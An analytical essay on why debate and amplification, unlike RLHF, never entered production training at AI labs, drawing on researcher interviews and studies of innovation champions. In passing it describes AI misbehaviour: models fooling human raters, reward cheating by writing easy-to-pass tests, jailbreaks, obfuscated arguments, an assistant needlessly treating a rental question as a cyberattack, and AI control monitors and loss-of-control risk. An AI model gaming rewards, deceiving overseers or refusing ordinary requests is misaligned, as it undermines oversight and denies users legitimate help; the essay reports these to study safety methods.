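In his 2023 account, Christiano intended RLHF as a first step towards debate and amplification. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in what would happen once people could no longer judge well. He wanted to show that such training was practical so that researchers would take that later problem seriously.

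Christiano also needed the same training methods for the later steps, because debate and recursive reward modelling, like RLHF, learn a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive. He had considered starting with simulated feedback, to show that a practical amount of feedback would be enough. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using real people straight away would be more convincing. Irving joined with a similar plan, to start with RLHF and then use debate to go beyond it.

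The success of human feedback may have removed the demand for debate and amplification. Christiano discusses a related worry, that RLHF hides problems and so keeps people from fixing them properly. He rejects it because he thinks developers without RLHF would use other quick fixes instead. That may be a good defence of RLHF research, but it also implies that developers will generally try easy remedies first and move on to a difficult one, such as debate, only when those fail.

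Christiano makes a similar point about RLHF itself. When a reader suggested that nobody else might have developed it, he said the most likely way for that to happen was that "hackier alternatives work just as well". Such alternatives didn't make RLHF unnecessary, but they may still do so for debate, since a stronger judge or a single critique has provided much of its benefit in experiments.

Christiano admitted one large mistake about timing. He had expected debate and methods that split up questions to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was "off by about 2 orders of magnitude", meaning these methods needed models roughly a hundred times larger, but RLHF was already useful at 1.3 billion parameters.

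This is Christiano's rough estimate from an online comment, and he didn't say whether he was counting parameters or computing power. But it fits what others were doing. In July 2022, the host of the podcast AXRP was still asking Irving how to get language models to debate usefully. If Christiano is right, nobody at OpenAI could have put debate into a product in 2020, however much authority they had.

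### The three methods compared

The table sets the three methods against the explanations that people might offer for their different fates.

| Factor | RLHF | Debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term product value | Customers could see it in single answers | Better judging on some tasks | None shown |
| Results with language models | Failed in 2017, worked by 2019 | Mixed, with the best training result in 2026 | Book summaries in 2021, much worse than people's |
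| Known flaw | Rewards what looks good to the rater | Obfuscated arguments | The same problem, plus accumulating errors |
| Extra cost | Human comparisons and a reward model | Critiques or whole debates for each verdict | Many model calls for each answer, and people to direct them |
| Useful while people can still judge? | Yes | A little | A little |
| Main substitutes | Imitating good answers | AI judges, single critiques, checking programs | Reasoning models, checking programs |
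| After its champions left OpenAI | Became the default | Continued at DeepMind | Little known work |
| Fit with a preference for experiment | Good | Partial | Partial |

Some of these rows separate RLHF from debate and amplification much less clearly than others. For example, all three methods had a known flaw and lost their main advocates at OpenAI.

### Departures, flaws and the neglect of theory

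The departure of its main advocates does not by itself explain why debate failed, because RLHF lost the same two people. Irving left OpenAI about two years before InstructGPT became the default, and Christiano left about one year before. By then, other people were already turning RLHF into a product, so it no longer depended on either man, whereas debate had no working system for others to take over.

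At least one OpenAI researcher, Long Ouyang, moved from debate to InstructGPT, so the lab kept some of the relevant expertise and used it on the method that was working.

Departures probably affected where debate research took place and how fast it went, but they don't explain why debate also stayed out of production where its supporters remained. DeepMind kept working on debate after Irving left and still has no known production use of it. The outcome was the same at Anthropic, where Bowman had collaborators.

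The obfuscated argument problem doesn't explain much either. Labs seem willing to use a method that may fail on future models as long as it helps with current ones. They used RLHF even though its inventors had watched a robot fool its raters in 2017, and they use constitutional AI even though Irving thinks it has a good chance of hitting the same problem as debate. The problem also appears in long arguments, so it hardly matters yet if models' debates break down after a few turns.

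The flaw may have left debate with fewer advocates at OpenAI, even though it wasn't what kept the method out of products. After finding it, Barnes and Christiano expected less of both debate and amplification, and Christiano soon returned to theory.

Irving believes the labs made these choices because they trust experiment and neglect theory. He told 80,000 Hours that they do hardly any theoretical work on alignment, because decades of machine learning have taught them that experiments get results. He thinks they used to dismiss theory and now say they want to do it, but still don't, for "various cultural and historical reasons".

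This explanation is only partly convincing for debate, which labs did test, first with people and then with models. DeepMind researchers also produced the first major repair to the theory of debate, in 2023. A lab that prefers experiments would adopt debate once the results looked good enough, so the explanation depends on what the experiments showed.

A better version of Irving's point is that mistakes in alignment may be harder to correct than mistakes that make a model weak. People notice when a model is weak, so labs can fix it. He gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which at one stage seemed superhuman when playing against versions of itself but then lost easily to a human player. The developers changed something and tried again. A mistake in alignment might not show up until the model is powerful enough to do serious damage, and the lab may then have no chance to correct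 it.

Debate is meant mostly for models that are too capable for people to supervise. A lab that judges methods by their effect on its current models will undervalue debate, even if the lab's researchers are sincere about safety. Debate's absence from production is therefore weak evidence about whether it would work on stronger models.

### Putting off the problem

A lab has little reason to pay for help with judging while its raters can judge well enough alone. If this is why debate wasn't used, we would expect labs to add help gradually as their raters begin to struggle, and they have done roughly that. OpenAI began with plain human comparisons, and by 2024 it was giving raters a model's criticisms of code, where people were missing bugs.

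Rohin Shah describes a similar delay with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. He told 80,000 Hours that Google DeepMind "hadn't even tried to stop the jailbreaks" when outside researchers were taking them as proof that companies couldn't align their models. He said its models weren't yet capable enough for the misuse to worry the company, which began trying once they were. This suggests that a company can care about a problem in principle but do little about it until it expects real harm.

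Shah also thinks that superhuman systems making arguments people can't follow would be a serious worry, but that current systems aren't like that. Debate was designed for that problem, and Shah was one of the people best placed to push for it at Google DeepMind. The host, Robert Wiblin, recorded the interview on 4 December 2025 and published it in June 2026, so Shah's view of current systems may already be somewhat out of date.

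Debate also wasn't needed earlier because labs made only light use of the kind of training whose problems it was meant to fix. Shah points out that debate assumes developers will build powerful systems with reinforcement learning, and that without it debate looks "pretty pointless". In the roughly six years between the debate proposal and OpenAI's release of o1 in 2024, language models got most of their ability from predicting text, and reinforcement learning mainly adjusted how they used it.

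But lack of need doesn't explain the labs' later choices. By then they needed better judging, at least in part, and they met that need with methods that took fewer resources. When raters started to miss errors, OpenAI gave them a critic model instead of a debate. If Irving is right, the labs also began to train on models' own verdicts for tasks that no program could check.

Whether a lab expects to need debate and amplification more in the future depends partly on how well it thinks good behaviour generalises from current models to superhuman ones. Irving and Amodei argued about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, and Amodei was more optimistic than Irving that good behaviour would generalise.

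Irving says some of his distrust comes from training models. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind trained Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things, which it learned fairly well. Then they added some training on poetry. Sparrow still behaved well on factual questions, but this did not carry over to poetry, and it would readily write horribly racist poems.

His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that a much more capable model would surely understand that the rule applied to poetry too. Irving replied that current models still make odd mistakes. When he asked Anthropic's Claude Fable about his rental contract, it treated the question as a possible cyberattack. He accepted that better models may generalise better, but thought the labs were relying on this too much. Both stories are about ordinary errors, so they don't settle the disagreement, which is about what happens above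 human level.

Amodei's view would lead a company to work mainly on giving its models good values, with debate as a side project. Anthropic fits that fairly well. Irving describes its approach as close to virtue ethics, in which the model learns general explanations of good conduct and a few strict rules. He says OpenAI relies on many more rules and more deference to people, yet it doesn't use debate in production either. So the disagreement can't be the whole explanation, even if it influenced one company's priorities.

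Irving also suggested there may have been an "evaporative cooling" effect, which seems to mean that people who distrust generalisation tend to leave the labs. If so, the departures may partly explain the lack of perceived need, because the people who stayed were less worried about doing without debate.

### Why verifiable rewards explain only the later years

Although verifiable rewards are an obvious substitute for debate, they came too late to explain why debate saw little use for most of its history. Debate was published six years before o1 appeared. Irving had expected reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning to take off somewhat earlier, and guesses that it first needed better tuning and base models that could reason for long enough without going wrong.

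Since 2024, direct checking has replaced judges on problems whose answers a developer can check, because those problems don't require a judge.

Labs have also been able to extend what they learn from checkable tasks to other work. Irving describes this as a gradual process. Customers use a model for work close to what it was trained on, and the developer sees which kinds of task it handles badly, then buys or generates data for them. He thinks labs can get a long way into work that no program can check by doing this, without relying on any surprising generalisation. Each step leaves fewer tasks for which debate is the obvious solution.

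Verifiable rewards probably reduced the urgency of a problem that labs had been able to put off anyway, but they don't seem to have been the main reason for debate's absence. If they had been, interest in debate should have collapsed after 2024, yet much of the experimental work on training models with debate, including DeepMind's, dates from 2026. Verifiable rewards may also have helped debate research by producing models that reason well enough to take part.

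### What it takes to change Gemini

A method that works on its own must also work in combination with everything else a company does to its models. Shah told 80,000 Hours that figuring out what to do about safety is now easier at Google DeepMind than implementing it. The company has to produce a single set of weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) for Gemini and run the model on a single system. The model must follow instructions, speak many languages, respond fast and be safe. Shah estimates there are around 100 such requirements, and a change meant to help with one can unexpectedly harm others.

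A rough calculation shows why this is so difficult. Suppose a change has only a 1% chance of harming each of the other 99 requirements, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it harms at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{99} \approx 0.63$$

The real chances are neither equal nor independent, so the exact figure means little. But a team making a small safety improvement may have to spend most of its time finding and repairing damage elsewhere. Shah says the company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. He advises outsiders to treat it as if it were apathetic, though he thinks it cares.

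His advice to researchers who want a company to use their work soon is quite specific:

- Choose a problem that the company already cares about, and ask somebody there before starting.
- Offer a solution or a way to measure the problem, since a better understanding alone will rarely be used.
- Report what the solution costs in computing power and in delay for the user.
- Avoid anything that requires many teams to change different parts of the system.
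- Try hard to make the obvious methods work before proposing a complicated one.

Debate does well on some of these points. It addresses a problem the company studies, and it needn't delay the user, because it can happen entirely during training. It does much worse on the last two. Debate changes the reward and therefore the weights, which are the hardest part of the product to alter. It also needs a critic, a judge and rules to stop the critic from fooling the judge. DeepMind's experiment needed a limit on critique length, and a production team would have to get that limit right for every kind of task.

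Shah also warns that academic papers often compare a new method with a simple one that nobody has tuned properly, which makes the new one look better. Someone deciding whether to use debate would want to know what a well-tuned AI judge could do with the same computing power, and the published training experiments don't show that.

RLHF faced many of the same obstacles. It changed the weights, required a new kind of training, and depended on a supply of human labelers. It could also damage other abilities, so OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining into the process to preserve GPT-3's performance on academic tests. OpenAI did all this because labelers strongly preferred the result. The harder a method is to implement, the larger its benefit has to be, and RLHF's benefit was large enough.

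AI control is an even more useful comparison. Shah said that work on control by Redwood Research, an outside nonprofit, had helped Google DeepMind more than any other external research. At the time, the company was hiring engineers to put control into practice, even though a monitor does little to make Gemini more attractive to customers and nobody at Redwood had authority inside the company.

So a safety method doesn't always need product value or an internal champion to be adopted. Control had the advantage that a monitor can run alongside the model without changing its weights. (Google DeepMind had always planned to monitor its systems, so Redwood's contribution was mainly a better way of thinking about it and testing it.)

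Lack of access to the people who train Gemini isn't a convincing explanation either, because Shah reports to Anca Dragan, who began as head of safety and now co-leads Gemini's post-training, the stage that would include debate. Shah's team can only advise, and Google's chief executive can overrule it, but Shah could take a strong case for debate directly to Dragan.

### How much cost a lab will accept

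A reward model could do most of the scoring in RLHF, so the researchers who dismissed the method as needing too much human time were wrong. Human time has also become less of an obstacle for debate, now that models can act as judges.

The extra computation remains an obstacle. Irving thinks the safest training methods may be 2 to 10 times slower than the alternatives. He believes labs could accept this during a temporary pause in the race between them, when they could move resources from capabilities to safety. He expects accepting it to be hard without some coordination. A lab that uses twice as much compute on each training step for a small gain in accuracy has less compute for other work.

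Labs spend heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning models because it makes the models noticeably better. High cost therefore explains why a method saw little use only if its benefit was too small to justify the cost. Amplification offered especially little benefit for its cost, as the book summaries showed.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The comparison with RLHF is strong evidence that debate and amplification did not see little use mainly because their advocates left or because of the theoretical flaw. Verifiable rewards came too late to explain the first six years. Labs ran experiments on debate for years, so a general preference for experiment over theory can't be the main cause either.

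The other four explanations are much harder to tell apart, because weak results, high costs, little product value and little need would each lead labs to adopt criticism and leave out the rest of debate. They also overlap. A method that greatly improved the judging of research plans would have obvious commercial value, and labs would probably pay for the extra computing. Debate may have little product value mainly because nobody has shown that it produces such an improvement.

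A lack of investment may also have caused some of debate's weak results. RLHF got a sizeable team, new infrastructure and several years of refinement after the first attempt to use it on language failed. No lab is known to have made a comparable effort to get debate training into a product. Christiano's estimate of the necessary model size suggests that more money wouldn't have helped much around 2020, but it has little bearing on the years since, when much larger models have been available.

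Future results could help explain why labs have made little use of debate. If debate clearly beat a well-tuned AI judge with equal computing power on work that no program can check, and labs still didn't use it, weak results and cost would no longer be good explanations. If labs adopted debate only after training on AI verdicts had visibly gone wrong in a released model, that would suggest they hadn't needed it before. A lab might already have compared debate with an AI judge in this way and kept the result private.

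For now, weak results relative to simpler methods seem the most important of the four reasons. They explain why neither debate nor amplification reached production, and why the labs use critics without the rest of the protocol. Lack of product value explains less by itself, because Google DeepMind is building control systems that also have little product value. Lack of need was probably just as important until about 2023, but it has become a less convincing explanation as labs have turned to models to judge work that people can't easily check.

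## Does this case show the limits of promoting a method from inside a lab?

Insiders kept research on debate going for eight years without getting it into the training of a released model, which shows one limit of promoting a method from inside a lab. The case is much weaker evidence that promoting a method from inside doesn't work, because the same people also promoted RLHF, which became standard, and debate may not have been ready for anyone to adopt.

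### What champions change

In a 1963 article on military innovation, Donald Schön wrote that "the new idea either finds a champion or dies". According to *Progress and Peril in the Championing Process* (Mirza, Pinsonneault and Tamblyn, 2008), Schön thought champions mattered because they take on an organisation's resistance, do more than their jobs require and put themselves at risk. Later researchers studied champions' personal qualities. Howell and Higgins (1990), for example, associated champions with charisma, inspiration and intellectual stimulation, but someone with all three can still promote a bad idea.

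Champions seem to affect a project's funding more than its quality. *Corporate Championing and Antagonism as Forms of Political Behavior* (Markham, 2000) found that champions of research and development projects secured resources and protected the projects from cancellation, but were as likely to support projects that performed badly as projects that performed well. Either champions don't pick better projects, or they don't improve the ones they pick, or both.

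The evidence from health care is similar. *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care* (Santos, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 35 studies. Seven looked at whether organisations used a new practice or technology more when it had a champion, and five found that they did. The evidence on whether individual staff and patients used it more, or had better results, was mixed or scarce. Most studies recorded only whether there was a champion, so they can't show what effective champions do differently.

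A champion can also produce misleading evidence. Mirza and colleagues followed a doctor who promoted a shared electronic record system for agencies serving a city's poor. The plan needed nearly 70 agencies, but only five had joined when he applied for funding, and his proposal said the project could go ahead even if others stayed out. He preferred to work with people who already agreed with him. A later survey found that 90% of users thought the system helped their work, but in one survey the researchers examined, every question was biased towards a positive answer. They also cite Royer (2003), who argued that a champion's belief can spread through an organisation and make a failing project very hard to stop.

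Barnes and Christiano, who championed debate, looked for ways to beat their own method and published the one they couldn't counter. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that enthusiasm alone kept work on debate going. DeepMind continued that work through several years of mixed results before a more encouraging experiment in August 2026, and it is too early to say whether this was patience or an unwillingness to stop.

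### Champions from the wrong department?

The champions in Markham's 2000 study worked in general management, marketing, production and customer service. Research staff saw them as political, because they favoured projects that suited the business over particular technologies. Debate's champions, by contrast, were researchers who cared about a technique and its long-term purpose.

In *Moving Technology From Lab to Market* (2002), Markham describes a "Valley of Death" between a discovery and a commercial product, and lists the steps a champion has to take to cross it. Debate's champions have completed only some of them.

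| What the champion has to do | Debate at the labs |
|---|---|
| Recognise that the idea has commercial value | Better judging would be valuable, but nobody has shown how much debate adds |
| Turn the discovery into a product | A working training method for mathematics problems, in 2026 |
| Make a business case | None known |
| Get resources and use them to reduce the risk | Years of experiments, but no known effort on the scale of a product |
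| Win approval for formal development | No known request |

Unlike RLHF, debate never had a separate group to take it into products. This may be one reason it didn't reach production, or there may have been no such group because nothing was ready to hand over.

Another approach is to start with the people who might use the method. *An Agency Perspective on New Technology Champions* criticises the usual view that champions side with a new technology and try to overcome users' reluctance, and proposes seeing champions as agents of the potential users. At a lab, the users would be the people who train its models. Someone acting for them would begin with a problem they already had, such as a model that had learned to cheat its reward, and might end up recommending something much simpler than debate.

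Champions also need colleagues who want something to change. *The Role of the Idea Champion in Innovation*, a study of workplace internet adoption in the 1990s, found support for a model in which a champion's influence depends on a supportive climate and some dissatisfaction with how work is currently done. DeepMind gave debate researchers a supportive climate, but their colleagues had less reason to be dissatisfied while people could still judge most of what models produced.

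Rohin Shah told 80,000 Hours that Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds about safety. He recalled that all of them, with perhaps one exception, named an improvement in what AI could do, such as GPT-4. This suggests that a champion's arguments may have much less effect than the arrival of the problem the champion is warning about. However, this is Shah's recollection rather than the survey's published results, and people may not notice how much their colleagues influence them.

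### Two failures that count as little more than one

Debate and amplification are too closely related to count as two independent tests of promoting a method from inside a lab. Overlapping groups of researchers at one lab proposed them in the same year. Both methods depend on people being able to judge small steps, and both face the problem of obfuscated arguments, so if one wasn't ready, the other probably wasn't either.

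Even two independent failures would tell us little, because most new methods fail anyway. Suppose that 10% of new training methods reach production without a champion. One theory is that champions double this to 20%, and the other is that they make no difference. Someone who starts out thinking the theories equally likely, and then sees one championed method fail, should now give the first theory a probability of

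$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.9} \approx 47\%$$

A second, independent failure would lower this only to 44%. But Irving and Christiano also championed RLHF, which succeeded. One failure and one success together would raise the probability to 64%:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 64\%$$

The starting figures are invented, and RLHF had advantages besides the people promoting it. But anyone who treats debate's limited use as evidence against Irving and Christiano's way of working should also treat RLHF's adoption as evidence for it.

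Nobody knows what would have happened without the people who promoted debate inside the labs. Work on it might have ended with the 2018 paper, or somebody else might have taken it up, as researchers at New York University later did. The labs might also have started using models as critics anyway, since asking a model to look for mistakes is a fairly obvious idea. Comparing debate with methods that had no such advocates would help answer the question, but those methods are hard to find because they often aren't developed far enough to leave a record.

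### Promotion, authority and readiness

"Promotion from inside failed" can mean three different things, and the evidence for them differs.

By the standard of Markham's findings, debate's champions promoted it well. They won staff and time for it at two labs, and DeepMind continued the work after Irving left. Amplification did worse, with little work known to have continued at OpenAI after Christiano left. The champions didn't get either method adopted in production training.

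It could also mean that the champions lacked control over training. This is true of Irving and of Shah, whose team only advises. But Shah doesn't want a veto. He told 80,000 Hours that asking for one treats the safety team as the company's adversary, when its job is to give decision-makers the right information. More authority might not have helped debate much anyway. Amodei has had that authority at Anthropic, but he would also have to believe the method is needed, and he may never have believed that.

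The third possibility is that debate and amplification weren't ready. This explanation has the most evidence behind it, and if it is right, we can learn little from the case about the limits of working inside a lab. No amount of skill or authority would have made a weak method worth using, and promoting one successfully could even have done harm. Shah gives an example of advice that reversed within two or three years. Safety researchers used to want more writing about alignment in models' training data, so that models could help with the research. Now many would rather remove it, partly because it might teach a model to play a malicious AI or to evade safeguards. A champion who had persuaded a lab to commit permanently to the earlier advice would have made things worse.

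A better test would be a method that clearly worked but that a lab still didn't use. DeepMind may have a candidate in myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), a training method Shah described, which is meant to stop a model from cheating over several steps.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also reinforces the way the model wrote them, so the model can learn to write tests that are easy to pass. With MONA, an overseer rewards the tests according to how useful they look, without waiting to see whether the program passes. The model then gains nothing from making them easy. Unlike debate, this works even if the overseer would never have noticed that the model was making the tests easy.

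The drawback is that an overseer may also reject a brilliant step they don't understand, though Shah suggests that debate could help with this. In the interview, recorded in December 2025, he thought it plausible that companies would use the method if cheating of this kind became a big problem. He also guessed that it would make current models more capable, because feedback on each step is more precise, though it would take much more human input. DeepMind hadn't tested that guess. If cheating over many steps becomes a serious problem and the labs still don't use MONA or something as good, that would be stronger evidence of a limit on what insiders can achieve than anything in the history of debate.

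### What the insiders left behind

Thanks to the champions, the labs did have people who had worked on the problem, such as Ouyang at OpenAI and the DeepMind researchers who ran the 2026 experiment. The champions' work also gave the labs a way to describe the problem, which Google DeepMind's safety plan uses.

Their most valuable result may have been the discovery of obfuscated arguments, years before models could argue well enough to produce them. Irving points out that in other fields, finding such obstacles is a famous achievement. Complexity theorists, for instance, celebrate three results that show why whole families of techniques can't settle whether P equals NP. He wants alignment researchers to value negative results too.

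But researchers can find a problem long before their colleagues understand it. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he hadn't fully understood obfuscated arguments until a couple of years earlier, although he had hired the person who ran the experiments. If one of debate's inventors took that long, the finding probably had little influence on colleagues who trained products.

It also isn't clear that this work had to happen inside a lab. Barnes's experiments used people as debaters, and a university could have run them. Lab access matters more for experiments that train strong models, but outsiders can run smaller versions with openly available models, as Wells and colleagues did in 2026.

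### Should safety researchers leave the labs?

Irving thinks many safety researchers should leave the labs. He argues that the labs already employ a lot of them, so one more adds less there than at a government body or a nonprofit with few. He accepts that it would probably be bad if they all left at once.

Researchers often resist this argument, he says, because each sees their own project as uniquely important. He suggests that they think of themselves more broadly, as people who could advise a government on many subjects, and expects the lab to pick up some of the work they leave behind. The history of these two methods partly supports this expectation. DeepMind picked up debate after he left, but OpenAI isn't known to have done the same for amplification.

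Governments also offer advantages that labs can't. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Irving worked close to national security experts and policymakers. He found that other governments sometimes listened more closely to evidence from the institute than they would have to the same evidence from a nonprofit. But these advantages don't give a researcher control over how a lab trains its models, so his argument is strongest for people who want to influence rules or slow the race between labs, and weaker for someone trying to get a particular method into production.

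Irving is relying on outside theory for that. His new organisation, Resolution, could have joined a lab and gained access to models, security and a close view of training. Its founders stayed independent because they wanted to speak freely and feared a "pull to uniformity". They think safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that urgent work on current models tends to draw in even people hired to do something else. Irving's time at DeepMind partly fits this, because his team built parts that debate would need but also worked on the safety of then-current models.

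The founders admit that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how anyone trains models at the largest scale. They hope automation will change that. A computer can check proofs, so AI systems can learn to prove theorems well and in large numbers. But choosing which theorems matter still takes judgment, and a lab still has to decide that a result in a simplified setting applies to its own models. Outside groups may also struggle to get access to the strongest models, because labs may refuse to share them without expensive security.

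Shah, by contrast, favors doing technical work inside companies. He told 80,000 Hours that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in what actually happens to make AI systems safe. By late 2025 his team mostly needed people willing to do the obvious thing and see it through to the finished model, which nobody can do from outside the company.

Shah and Irving both expect safety to depend on people inside and outside the labs, and they differ mainly on where another good researcher would contribute the most. If Shah had to change careers, his top two choices would be a public scorecard of companies' safety practices and work on using AI to speed up governance. He also favours outside auditors with good access, partly because they wouldn't share the biases of company staff. Irving wants labs to test and scale up what Resolution finds.

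### Christiano's return to OpenAI

Christiano is trying a third option, overseeing a lab without working on its models. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he wrote that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve too fast for people to keep control. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

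He joined because he thought a leading developer could do a lot by itself, such as strengthening its safeguards, slowing down when necessary and publishing evidence about risks. He hoped to help the board's safety committee make sure that OpenAI did these things. He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

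One critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, replied that such ties had led safety researchers, including both of them, to act with less integrity. The critic argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety community over the past decade, and that anyone who joins one gives up the ability to say so plainly. Another reader asked about the agreement Christiano signed when he left OpenAI in 2021. Christiano confirmed that it was the company's standard agreement, which included a promise not to disparage OpenAI, and that he had never discussed this in public. He also said he held no OpenAI shares. A reader who had been worried about the agreement found his explanation reasonable.

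Others defended the decision. Some thought it sensible for a few thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and give up some freedom to speak publicly while others stay independent. One reader trusted Christiano to resign and explain why if the job required it. Another thought his statement sounded more alarmed than his earlier writing, even though he had softened its tone because he was a director.

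The critics are right that affiliation has a cost, since Christiano both times accepted limits on what he could say. But the history of debate doesn't show that affiliation corrupted the research. He and Barnes published a serious flaw in their own method while they worked at OpenAI. That is weak evidence of whether a director would speak out, because a company can tolerate a flaw in an experimental method much more easily than a public statement that its next product is unsafe.

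The seat's value also depends on the committee's power. Under a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, the committee can require safeguards and halt a release. One reader objected that most of the danger comes before release, while a company trains a model and uses it internally. If so, the power to require safeguards may matter more than the power to stop a release. The committee could, for example, ask OpenAI to show that its models haven't learned to fool the systems that grade them, and let the company's researchers decide whether debate is the best way to show this.
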